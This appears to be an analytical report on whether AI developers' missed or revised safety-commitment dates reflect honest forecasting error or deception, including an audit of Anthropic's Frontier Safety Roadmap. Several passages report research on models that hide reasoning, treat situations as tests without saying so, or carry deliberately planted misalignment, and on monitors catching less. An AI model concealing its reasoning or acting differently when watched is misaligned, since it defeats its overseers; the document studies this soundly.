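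When an AI developer revises a date, the size of its forecasting error depends on which date we use as the baseline. If a company postpones a safeguard from May to September and delivers it in September, it is four months late by the first date and on time by the second. A customer who relied on the May date should use it to measure the harm. To judge honesty, we have to compare each date with what the company knew when it issued it.

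Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui attributed cost overruns to project complexity and changes in scope. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that these raise costs but deny that they are the root cause. They argue that planners know projects grow, run into difficult ground and suffer bad weather, yet keep underestimating these problems. This is a good reply to anyone who blames bad luck, because growth that recurs across projects is predictable. It is much weaker evidence that planners lied, since a sincere optimist would also leave out the growth.

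For a safeguard, a change of scope means a change in what counts as "ready". A developer might promise a filter by July, meaning one that stops all the attacks its testers know about. If outside researchers publish a new kind of attack in June, the team may decide that the filter isn't ready until it stops that one too. The filter would then be late only because the definition had changed, and the delay might be good for safety. A developer can also drop a requirement to meet its date, which makes the forecast look better than it was. Writing down the definition at the time of the announcement would make either change visible. The delay would point to deception only if somebody already knew that the filter would have to meet the harder standard and didn't allow for this in the announced date.

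Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also called "error or lie" a false choice. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that they had never treated the two as mutually exclusive. That is a fair description of their 2009 article, but the criticism has some merit when applied to the 2002 one.

The reply also repeated the argument that honest errors would be close to random, which Eliasson and Fosgerau had refuted five years earlier. Flyvbjerg and Bester later collected 2,062 public investments from 104 countries and found average overruns in all eight categories, from bridges to power plants, according to the blog Conversable Economist. This larger sample doesn't make the argument valid, because it still includes only completed projects that somebody had chosen.

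The critics did not accept sincere optimism as the explanation either. *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era* (Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2019) later argued that the evidence for the planning fallacy in transport rested on "methodological artifacts".

### Why honest forecasters might not learn

The argument that sincere optimists would have learned from decades of overruns holds only if forecasters find out about their errors and know what caused them. Eliasson reports that Swedish planning documents usually record, at best, what planners added to or removed from a project, and rarely what each change cost. Even an experienced planner would struggle to learn from such records.

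At an AI developer, the people who made a forecast may have left or changed teams before the forecast date arrives. If a quarter of a team leaves each year, only 56% of its original members remain after two years. Their replacements inherit the plan but may never hear how the previous plan turned out.

The argument from persistence is also harder to make against AI developers, who have published safety frameworks only since 2023 and so have no decades-long record of unchanged errors. However, a safeguard may take months where a railway takes a decade, so a team that stays together can see the results of several forecasts in two years. If turnover causes the errors, stable teams should become more accurate, while teams that keep losing members should not. If a stable team with good records keeps announcing dates that are too early, lost experience is not the reason, though the team may still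 be sincere, as Seymour Fox was about the textbook.

### Can anyone test for strategic misrepresentation?

Flyvbjerg argued that promoters understate costs and that the projects that win approval are often the most misrepresented, which he called the "survival of the unfittest". Osland and Strand (2010), in *The Politics and Institutions of Project Approval*, objected that he had no figures for the rejected projects. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether the approved projects were more misrepresented than the rejected ones.

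Osland and Strand were also unconvinced by the interviews in which planners admitted to misleading forecasts, because examples of lying don't show that lying is the main cause of the errors. Denials might not have counted against the theory either, because someone who already believed it could say that the planners were lying to the researchers too. Osland and Strand compare this reasoning to what the philosopher Paul Ricoeur called the hermeneutics of suspicion, the practice of looking for hidden interests behind whatever people do.

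In their 2018 reply to Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, Flyvbjerg and colleagues said that planners' on-the-record statements in interviews established that deception caused low estimates. The interviews are good evidence that it did in some cases, but they don't show how much of the error deception explains, which was Osland and Strand's question.

Osland and Strand's evidence from Norway is mixed. In an evaluation of eight Norwegian road projects, five cost less than estimated and seven brought larger benefits than forecast, which we would not expect if planners routinely exaggerated, though eight projects is a very small sample. In the city of Kristiansand, planners recommended a cheap road, but the council wanted a more expensive one that was better for the urban environment. The national authorities sided with the council, so the option with the lower cost estimate was not chosen. However, some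 Norwegian researchers and members of parliament had seen misrepresentation as a problem after the auditor general reported on cost overruns. Osland and Strand conclude that the theory of strategic misrepresentation holds in some cases but not in others.

A claim about one forecast is easier to test than a theory about a whole profession. Anyone at an AI developer who knowingly announced a date that was too early must have expected a later one. A complete set of internal plans with the same date as the announcement would count against the accusation, while a plan with a later date would support it. Critics should say beforehand which findings would change their minds. Otherwise they may treat an employee's denial, as well as an admission, as proof of deception.

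### Beliefs that follow interests

A forecast may serve the speaker's interests perfectly and still be sincere. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of participants the same file on a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One member of each pair played the motorcyclist and the other played the driver. Before they bargained over a settlement, each privately predicted what the judge would award and could earn a small bonus for a close prediction.

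The motorcyclists' predictions were about $18,600 higher than the drivers' when participants learned their roles before reading the file, and about $6,900 higher when they learned them afterward. Pairs who learned their roles first also failed to settle more often (28% against 6%). Everyone knew their role by the time they made a prediction, so deliberate shading should have produced about the same gap in both groups. The difference suggests that knowing which side they were on changed how participants read the evidence. The bonus was only $1, and a short experiment can't show how far an executive's beliefs might shift over a year in which a product launch depends on them.

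An error that benefits the forecaster isn't necessarily deliberate, because a reward can change what people believe as well as what they say. Self-deceived and deceptive forecasters would both make errors that favor their interests, grow with the reward and last as long as it does. If an AI developer's errors fit this pattern, that is evidence against bad luck and against a general optimism that stays the same whatever the stakes, but the developer could still be either deceiving itself or lying.

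Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, argue that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. Someone who believes a false claim doesn't show the signs of conscious lying, and may be punished less if the claim is exposed. If this is right, the situations where a lie would be most valuable and most closely watched may also encourage sincere false beliefs. The bargaining experiments aren't enough to establish this evolutionary account, but they do show that a motive for lying is not proof of a lie.

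A company can also benefit from optimism without changing anyone's beliefs. Eliasson suggests that particularly optimistic people are more likely to become project managers and lobbyists. An AI developer might ask two engineers how long a safeguard will take and put the one who says 6 months in charge instead of the one who says 15. This is the same selection effect, applied to people instead of plans. The chosen engineer may be sincere, and the executive may have mistaken optimism for ability.

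Comparing a person's forecasts across different subjects could help separate these explanations. A natural optimist should predict dates that are too early even on tasks where an early date brings no advantage, while self-deceived and deceptive forecasters should do so mainly when it benefits them. An investigator could try to distinguish self-deception from deception by asking for a confidential estimate and rewarding accuracy. A self-deceived forecaster would probably repeat the public date, while a deceptive one would have a reason to give a later date.

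Another approach is to make forecasters consider the evidence against their own view. In a follow-up to the lawsuit experiment, the two sides' predictions differed by about $4,700 when participants had to list weaknesses in their own case, and by about $21,800 when they did not. If a manager's private estimate moves from 6 months to 12 after such an exercise, the manager was probably not hiding the later date.

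Investigators can seldom run such tests before a deadline passes, but they may be able to see how people prepared for it. Suppose a developer pays human reviewers to check a model's answers until an automatic filter is ready, and announces in January that the filter will be ready in July. A manager who believes this has a reason to let the reviewers' contract end in the summer. If the manager instead extends the contract that January until April of the next year, this might be ordinary caution or a sign that the manager never expected the filter by July.

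## What did AI developers say would be ready, and what happened?

AI developers have kept some of their safety promises, missed others and replaced a few before they came due. Many of these promises are tied to an event instead of a date, usually the release of a model that crosses a capability threshold. The record below comes from the companies' own documents and from two critics. Gallagher wrote *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* covers the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

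Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are increasingly strict sets of safeguards. ASL-3 is partly for models that could substantially help someone obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. MASK is an honesty test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers when it is pressured to lie.

| Statement | Made | Due | Outcome | Could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI: an updated version of its draft safety framework | 10 February 2025 | 10 May 2025 | Late: 20 August 2025 | Yes, from the dated documents |
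| Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards before it releases a model that needs them | September 2023 | Release of such a model | Kept in May 2025 | Partly: Anthropic judges whether they are adequate |
| Anthropic: a definition of ASL-4 by the time it reaches ASL-3 | September 2023 | May 2025, as it turned out | Replaced in October 2024, and met only in part | Yes, by comparing versions of the policy |
| Anthropic: an independent trust appoints three of its five directors | Reported May 2024 | November 2024 | Apparently late: only four directors listed in May 2025 | Partly: the list doesn't show who appointed them |
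| Anthropic: an in-house method for finding weaknesses in its filters | February 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Early: 6 October 2026 | Partly: Anthropic ran the comparison itself |
| xAI: no release of a model that lies half the time or more on MASK | 20 August 2025 | Every release | Exceeded a week later; xAI says the limit didn't apply | Yes, from the score |
| OpenAI: safeguards against misalignment in certain high-capability models | Standing rule | Release of GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Disputed | Partly: the rule is public but its meaning is contested |
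| Google: new risk evaluations after a material gain in performance | Standing rule | Release of an updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | Disputed | No, not from what Google told the Midas Project |
| Anthropic: interpretability that reliably detects most model problems | April 2025 | "By 2027" | Open | Hardly: no agreed test |

OpenAI's best-known goal with a deadline was set in July 2023, when it aimed to solve the core problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. That deadline isn't until July 2027.

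### Promises that have come due

xAI's framework is the clearest case of a late delivery. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. xAI (2025) had only a draft by then, and planned to release "an updated version" within three months. xAI reissued the draft on 20 February with the same sentence, so the due date was either 10 or 20 May. xAI dated its next version 20 August. The slippage ratio is 2.1 from the first draft and 2.0 from the second. Gallagher counts from the Seoul deadline instead and calls the framework six months late.

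Writing a policy depends less on luck than research does, so bad luck is a weaker excuse for a late policy than for a late safeguard. But xAI had promised only an updated version, so a few small edits in May would have met the deadline, and it may have chosen to do more work instead. The draft had left its thresholds as "X%", with suggested figures. The August version set two actual thresholds, requiring models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and to lie less than half the time on MASK. It set no limits for six public tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, although the draft had suggested some. xAI said it planned to add more thresholds but gave no date.

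Most of the other well-known developers published frameworks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It lists twelve developers that have published one, including Microsoft, Amazon and the Korean company Naver. The list doesn't include the date each framework first appeared, so it can't show who met the Seoul deadline.

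Anthropic kept its promise about ASL-3 safeguards, activating them when it released Claude Opus 4. They included classifiers, AI systems that check the model's inputs and outputs for material on weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that the model needed the safeguards, but it accepted their drawbacks because it could no longer rule out the need. Outsiders can confirm when Anthropic activated the safeguards more easily than how well they work, because Anthropic decides both when a model needs them and whether they are good enough.

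The same release was the deadline for a commitment Anthropic made in 2023, to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 version of its policy was outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. By May 2025 the company had set capability thresholds for ASL-4, but it hadn't published the detailed "warning sign evaluations" that the original commitment included. Anthropic didn't note the change in the policy's main version history, but discussed it in a marked-up PDF linked from the same page.

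The disputes over OpenAI and Google are about how to interpret the companies' own rules. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that can also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it has no robust way to measure. Google's updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google first said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later that it had carried out additional ones. Either company may have sincerely read its rule that way. Nobody had predicted when the safeguard or evaluation would be ready, so neither case is a forecasting error.

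We can infer more about what a company knew from the MASK case. A week after xAI published its limit of 50%, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding, but the sentence that sets the limit makes no such exception. Because the gap was only a week, somebody at xAI could probably have found out that the next release would exceed the limit. But that person may not have written the framework, so the short gap is about as good evidence of carelessness or bad coordination as of insincerity.

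### The goal of detecting most model problems by 2027

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model as it produces an answer. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

In the same essay, Amodei said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). He compared this to an MRI scan. The 2027 goal of detecting most problems is a lower bar than a full scan, so the two dates don't contradict each other. But they suggest that he was confident about the early 2030s and only hopeful about 2027. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026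 or 2027, and feared that interpretability would not be ready. The 2027 goal may therefore reflect when the tools would be needed more than how long they would take to build.

Because Amodei published the two dates together, a miss in 2027 would be weak evidence that he had misled anyone.

Amodei was also frank in the essay about how far the field had to go. In a medium-sized model, Anthropic had found over 30 million features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, which would mean the company had found about 3% at best. More encouragingly, in one exercise a team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

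Anthropic has since made real progress. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. When the reconstruction is close, the description has probably preserved much of the information. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was treating a situation as a test, although it hadn't written that it was. Auditing agents with the tool also did better than those without it on a benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model. These results show that interpretability can detect some serious problems, but not what share of all problems it detects.

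*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed direction over the past year. The team had mainly been trying to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may catch less. Another is that the team has had to investigate real incidents of misbehaviour. Lindsey also reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text already support Anthropic's production monitors. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

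The new priorities still serve the 2027 goal, and may even suit it better, because a monitor can detect a problem without explaining the whole model. But the team's judgement of its own tools bears directly on whether they can do this "reliably". Anthropic had not reached the goal four weeks before the start of 2027, which is the deadline if "by 2027" means before the year begins. If it means by the end of 2027, the company has another year, and AI research is moving fast enough that it would be unwise to rule out success.

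Even then, people could disagree about whether Anthropic had succeeded. Suppose testers plant 100 flaws in a set of models and the tools find 70. That is most of the planted flaws, but nobody knows how many natural flaws the tools missed, or whether those resemble the planted ones. Anthropic could have avoided this difficulty by naming a test, a detection rate and an acceptable rate of false alarms when it set the goal.

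Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had already made a similar move. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Smith and several colleagues, describes a shift over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems of direct practical use. When two competing companies change course in the same way, technical difficulty is a more likely cause than either company's private motives. But some specialists were losing confidence in full reverse-engineering around April 2025, when Amodei wrote that the field was "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". That could be ordinary scientific disagreement. Only Anthropic's internal discussions from that spring could show whether its own researchers shared his view.

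### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a much larger promise in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under earlier versions, it would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Anthropic's earlier promise to pause was weaker than it looked. GovAI explains that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version widened the exception to cover any competitor that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people believed that the pause was binding, and Anthropic failed to correct them.

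Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. It argued that if it paused alone, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could force an expensive pause. According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, said that the pressure was enormous but that he didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under it.

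The same pressure would have affected forecasts. An executive who expected a safeguard to be ready in time could put off considering a pause, so the old policy gave executives an incentive to be optimistic about dates as well as capabilities. Version 3 removes that incentive, but it also reduces the consequences of a wrong forecast for Anthropic, which no longer has to stop if the safeguard is late.

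Gallagher quotes a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient. GovAI's reviewers worried that Anthropic was now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks and that other companies would use the change as an excuse, but they viewed the change more favourably as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought it better for a company to admit its constraints than to leave in place a promise it would not keep. Anthropic also kept its ASL-3 safeguards and introduced the public roadmap and the Risk Reports.

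Outsiders can examine those reports to some extent. METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the report for August 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers write that they changed none of their conclusions. But they worked only from the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

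Replacing a promise to pause differs from missing a forecast. A safeguard can be late even if everyone tried to finish it on time, whereas pausing is the company's own decision. By dropping the promise, Anthropic showed that it was unwilling to be bound by it in 2026. This doesn't show that the company was insincere in 2023, when it had fewer competitors close behind it and perhaps more hope of regulation. A 2023 memo in which its leaders agreed never to pause would be evidence of insincerity.

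When a developer announces that it is replacing a promise, the people who were relying on it at least get a warning, but it becomes harder to count the promises kept. If a developer makes ten promises, keeps four, misses two and withdraws four, it has kept 67% of those that came due but only 40% of those it made. Leaving out the withdrawn promises would reward a developer for cancelling promises it was about to miss, while counting them as missed would treat a sensible change of plan as a failure. An auditor should report withdrawn promises separately.

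### What the outside surveys measure

The most systematic survey, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers promises without deadlines. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House's request, on matters such as testing models for dangers and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The researchers divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, searched each company's public disclosures up to the end of 2024, and gave a point for each indicator they found enough evidence the company had met.

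The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024 and so had about five months to act. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed. Wang and colleagues gave a zero both when a company had published nothing and when it had published too little, and they acknowledge that companies may have good reasons to keep security measures secret. Some of the companies hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect. A zero therefore doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, and a high score depends on what the company says about itself. Because the commitments are vaguely worded, it is also hard to establish that a company was late. Obsolete complains that Google DeepMind took weeks to publish a safety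 report for its flagship model in spring 2025, but the commitment to report publicly on safety had set no deadline.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates companies' safety practices. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June and a survey that five companies answered. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The experts judged practices against absolute standards and chose their own weights, so the grades depend heavily on their views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk from AI and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises open models,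 whose users can add their own safety controls.

A company can earn a good grade despite breaking or withdrawing a promise. The index found that its four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Mistral came last, but the index criticises it for having no full safety framework, so it had made few promises that it could break.

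The Midas Project looks for changes and violations, so its work is useful for finding cases but not for estimating how common they are. A reader who saw only an accurate list of ten broken promises couldn't tell whether the developer had kept 90 others or none. News coverage has the same bias. Obsolete acknowledged that Anthropic appeared to be following through on most of its commitments, but its headline was about backpedalling.

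Companies' own lists tend to undercount misses, since a developer chooses which goals to publish and often judges for itself whether it has met them. The nine statements in the table come from both critics and companies, so the proportion of misses among them is weak evidence of how often developers miss their dates. To estimate that, an auditor would need a complete list of promises, compiled before anyone knew the outcomes.

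## What does an audit of one developer's safety roadmap show?

By 5 December 2026, seven of the twelve dated goals in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* had come due or been completed early. The company met five on time, one 138 days late and one only in part. Anthropic publishes the goals before their outcomes are known, so a critic can't compile the list from failures alone.

### Rules for scoring the goals

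An ex post audit needs rules that settle the awkward cases in advance. These are the rules behind the count above:

1. Each dated deliverable counts as one goal, even if the company puts two of them under one heading.
2. The clock runs from the first version that names both the deliverable and a date, so that a developer can't improve its record by moving the date. The auditor notes every later revision and the reason for it.
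3. The delivery date is the day the company finished or published the work, which may be earlier than the day it logged the result.
4. Each goal scores "met", "met late", "met in part", "withdrawn" or "not yet due". "Withdrawn" is only for goals that the company cancels before the deadline. If it drops a goal afterwards, the auditor scores what it had delivered by then.
5. The auditor accepts the company's account of its internal work unless public evidence contradicts it.

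A longer audit would also need a score for overdue goals with no evidence of progress, but Anthropic had no such goals. Anthropic published the outcomes before anyone wrote these scoring rules, so the rules were not fixed in advance, and it is worth also counting the same goals under rival rules.

### The results

All dates are in 2026 unless the table gives another year.

| Goal | Set | First due | What happened | Score |
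|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three ambitious security projects | 19 February | 1 April | Two begun by 2 April | Met |
| Internal report on retaining customers' data | 19 February | 1 April | Finished 29 March | Met |
| Policy roadmap for governments | 19 February | 1 July | Published 10 June | Met |
| In-house attacks on its own filters that match outsiders' | 19 February | 1 January 2027 | Finished 6 October | Met |
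| Prototype for verifying which model produced an output | 2 April | 30 September | Finished 30 September | Met |
| Secure research environment, Phase 1 | 2 April | 15 May | Finished 30 September | Met late |
| "Upholding Claude's Constitution" | 19 February | 1 October | Partly delivered, retired 19 October | Met in part |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 19 February | 1 January 2027 | Open | Not yet due |
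| "Eyes on everything" monitoring of its own AI development | 19 February | 1 January 2027 | Open | Not yet due |
| Security improvements across the company | 19 February | 1 July 2027 | Open, widened 19 October | Not yet due |
| Policy proposal on outside evaluators | 19 October | 15 December | Open | Not yet due |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | 19 October | 15 January 2027 | Open | Not yet due |

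Anthropic published its policy roadmap three weeks before the deadline but didn't log it as complete until 8 July, a week after the deadline. In the log entry, Anthropic listed its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) as the document that fulfilled the goal. The framework is dated June 2026, and Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* (2026) puts its publication on Wednesday 10 June.

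It is more debatable whether the framework is everything the goal described. The goal was a set of proposals to manage AI risks "globally", but Anthropic wrote the framework mainly for the US federal government and encouraged other governments to adapt it. Anthropic also called its plans for helping society withstand uncontrolled AI systems and automated research "less developed" in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the page that launched the framework. The score is still "met" because the framework proposes testing, independent evaluation and a government power to block dangerous models, and the goal did not specify how international the proposals should be.

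Under its data retention goal, Anthropic promised to write an internal report and then, within six weeks, either publish a new goal or announce that it wouldn't. On 5 May it announced that it wouldn't, explaining that it was already undertaking a major project on data retention for some future models, and that its internal processes put enough pressure on that work without a public date. This satisfied the goal's detailed wording. But the goal's summary said Anthropic would "set new Frontier Safety Roadmap goals" based on the report, so anyone who read only the summary would have expected new goals.

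The verification prototype checks that an output came from a particular set of model weights, to guard against an attacker who breaks in and alters a model after training. Anthropic reports that the prototype runs on its production systems, and that a related measure, signing all its internal model traffic, has caught one harmless fault. It used to call the technique "provable inference" but now calls it "inference verification", because it thinks strict proof is only one of several ways to get the assurance it wants. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists a research post on the subject that outsiders can examine.

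Anthropic gives 30 September, the deadline, as the completion date for both this prototype and the secure research environment. It may just have reviewed both that day, in which case we can't tell from the dates when either was ready.

### The secure research environment

This project explores how Anthropic's staff would work under extreme security, with isolated networks and few remote connections, and how much productivity they would lose. Phase 1 was an inventory of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. On 2 April the company gave itself 43 days to finish it. On 5 May, ten days before the deadline, it extended the total to 181 days. The slippage ratio is 4.2, much worse than the 1.6 for the thesis students studied by Buehler and colleagues.

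The log entry for the postponement records the shift of resources to wider security improvements and, less prominently, that early discussions had left the company sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. The project may have lost priority partly because it looked less promising, which would be a sensible reason for delay but is still a change of plan. By October, Anthropic was planning to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", so it may have been too pessimistic in May.

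Anthropic finished the same work on time by the February version of the roadmap, which said that each security project should lead to "a working answer to the key open questions within 6 months". Counted from 2 April, that period ended on 2 October, and Anthropic finished two days earlier. The score is "met late" because the first date set for Phase 1 itself was 15 May.

The environment was also supposed to include physical security to match its digital security, but Anthropic says it "did not focus" on this, "in favor of other work". However, Phase 1 required only the inventory and the analysis. Anthropic reports that it completed the inventory, and it went beyond the requirements by building prototype environments to measure the loss of productivity, so the score is "met late" rather than "met in part".

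An auditor could easily get the dates wrong because of a typing error in the roadmap. After the May revision, it gave the new deadline as 15 September in one place, which Anthropic corrected to 30 September on 29 July. The May copy of the page (Anthropic, 2026) still has the wrong date, while the archive of former goals has the right one under the heading for the version set on 5 May. Anthropic disclosed the correction and gained nothing from the mistake. But an auditor with only the May copy would have recorded another 15 days of delay, and one with only the archive would not have known that the date had been corrected. Auditors should therefore save their own dated copies of the page.

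### The test of in-house attacks

Red-teaming means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic also runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find a way past its filters. In February it aimed to develop an internal red-teaming method that would match or exceed the combined ability of the bounty's hundreds of participants. It had "moderate confidence" because it had a technical approach in mind but thought progress on this research problem would be hard to predict.

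The final test covered 24 pairs, each combining one of eight questions about biological weapons with one of three generations of filters. For each pair, Anthropic compared its automated system's result with the best human submission. The system did better on 23 pairs and tied on one. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months. Anthropic had forecast 316 days for the whole goal and took 229, a slippage ratio of 0.72.

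Comparing the system with the best submission in each pair is a demanding standard, because it sets the system against the strongest of many attackers. But the 24 results are weaker evidence than 24 independent ones would be. They come from the same eight questions repeated across three generations of filters, and a system that does well on a question against one generation will probably do well on it against the others. The goal also covered chemical weapons, but the bounties in the comparison covered only biological ones. Anthropic chose, ran and graded the test itself, and has promised a more detailed post without giving a date.

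An automated attacker tends to improve as the underlying models do, so rapid AI progress may have made this goal easier to meet than it looked in February. If so, safety work that AI can automate may often be finished early, while work that depends on people or buildings may not.

### The alignment goal

Claude's Constitution is Anthropic's public statement of how its models should behave. The goal named after it was really a bundle of practices, and the company's own account of them is mixed:

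- It says it has kept the public text up to date.
- It checked a sample of its training data for conflicts with the Constitution, but no longer does so routinely, because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed.
- It used interpretability in its alignment assessments and reported the evidence in all its recent system cards.
- It tested its arguments for the models' safety by using deliberately misaligned models, "though not as extensively as we had intended".

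Outsiders can see some of this last work. One section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) draws on experience with adversarially designed training to argue that severe hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". But Anthropic had planned to test its arguments "thoroughly" and admits it did less than planned, so the score is "met in part".

The reason for ending the training-data check is plausible, but a check may find nothing because the data are clean or because the check is weak. Planting known violations in the sample would help show which.

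Anthropic also changed its deadline for updating the public text. It first planned to update it within 90 days of relevant internal updates. On 10 July it changed this to within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the new version, and called the change a clarification. It can also postpone the deadline. If the company revised the text internally on 1 March and deployed a model trained on it on 1 June, the public version would now be due on 30 August instead of 30 May.

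On 19 October, 18 days after the due date, Anthropic retired the whole goal while it reflects on "which goals are most effective for alignment". The roadmap now has no alignment goal with a target date, although alignment is one of its four main subjects. Anthropic still lists systematic alignment audits among the things it expects to have accomplished by the time AI can automate the work of large research teams.

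### How much the rules matter

| Scoring rule | Met | Met late | Met in part | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dates, ordinary reading of the goals | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Revised dates, ordinary reading | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Anthropic's own labels | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First dates, strictest reading | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Anthropic labels six of the goals completed or fulfilled and one retired, so readers have to open the explanations to see that anything was late or incomplete. On the strictest reading, the red-teaming goal loses credit for leaving out chemical weapons, the policy roadmap for concentrating on the United States, and the secure environment for neglecting physical controls.

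Anthropic met between 43% and 86% of its goals, depending on the scoring rule. Accepting the revised date changes the score of one goal, while reading the wording strictly changes the scores of three. The choice of baseline made an enormous difference in the Swedish transport projects that Eliasson studied, but for this roadmap, how each goal is interpreted matters more than which date is used. A developer that wants a fair audit should therefore specify each deliverable as exactly as its date.

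The delays are also very uneven. For the six goals that Anthropic finished, the median slippage ratio is 0.96, but the mean is 1.45. The secure environment accounts for nearly all the delay, and without it the mean would be 0.90. A reader who saw only the mean would wrongly conclude that Anthropic usually runs late.

### Confidence and kind of goal

Anthropic stated its confidence in four of the seven goals, and it gave separate estimates for parts of the Constitution goal. That makes six estimates to compare with the results:

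| Part of the roadmap | Stated confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning the security projects | High | Met |
| Data retention report | High | Met |
| Alignment assessments, apart from interpretability | High | Less red-teaming than intended |
| In-house attacks on filters | Moderate | Met early |
| Interpretability in alignment assessments | Moderate | Met |
| Updating the Constitution and checking training data | Moderate | Done at first, then the check stopped |

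Two of the three high-confidence estimates were fully met, as were two of the three moderate-confidence ones. Six estimates are too few to test calibration. If "high" meant 90% and the three high-confidence estimates were independent, at least one would still fall short 27% of the time.

The shortfall in red-teaming is more informative than the count. In February, directly after stating its high confidence, Anthropic wrote that it had carried out only limited exercises so far and that thorough red-teaming would require more. Because it disclosed this weakness eight months before the shortfall, concealment is a less likely explanation for the miss, but the disclosure also makes "high" a strange description of its confidence.

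Both research goals, the automated attacker and the verification prototype, were met by their first dates. The late goal required only an inventory and an analysis, and the company says it was late because the resources went elsewhere. The incomplete goal was a set of practices that the company has to keep up after the first success. With so few goals, the pattern could be chance, but it fits competing priorities better than a general planning fallacy, which should have made most of the goals late.

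### What a self-graded roadmap can hide

The goals are meant as a "forcing function", so setting a public date helps the company meet it. If a public goal is about to slip, managers can still meet it on time by moving people from work that the public doesn't know about, which delays a safeguard that isn't on the roadmap. A good score is evidence that the company takes its public dates seriously, but weaker evidence of how well it forecasts work that has no public date.

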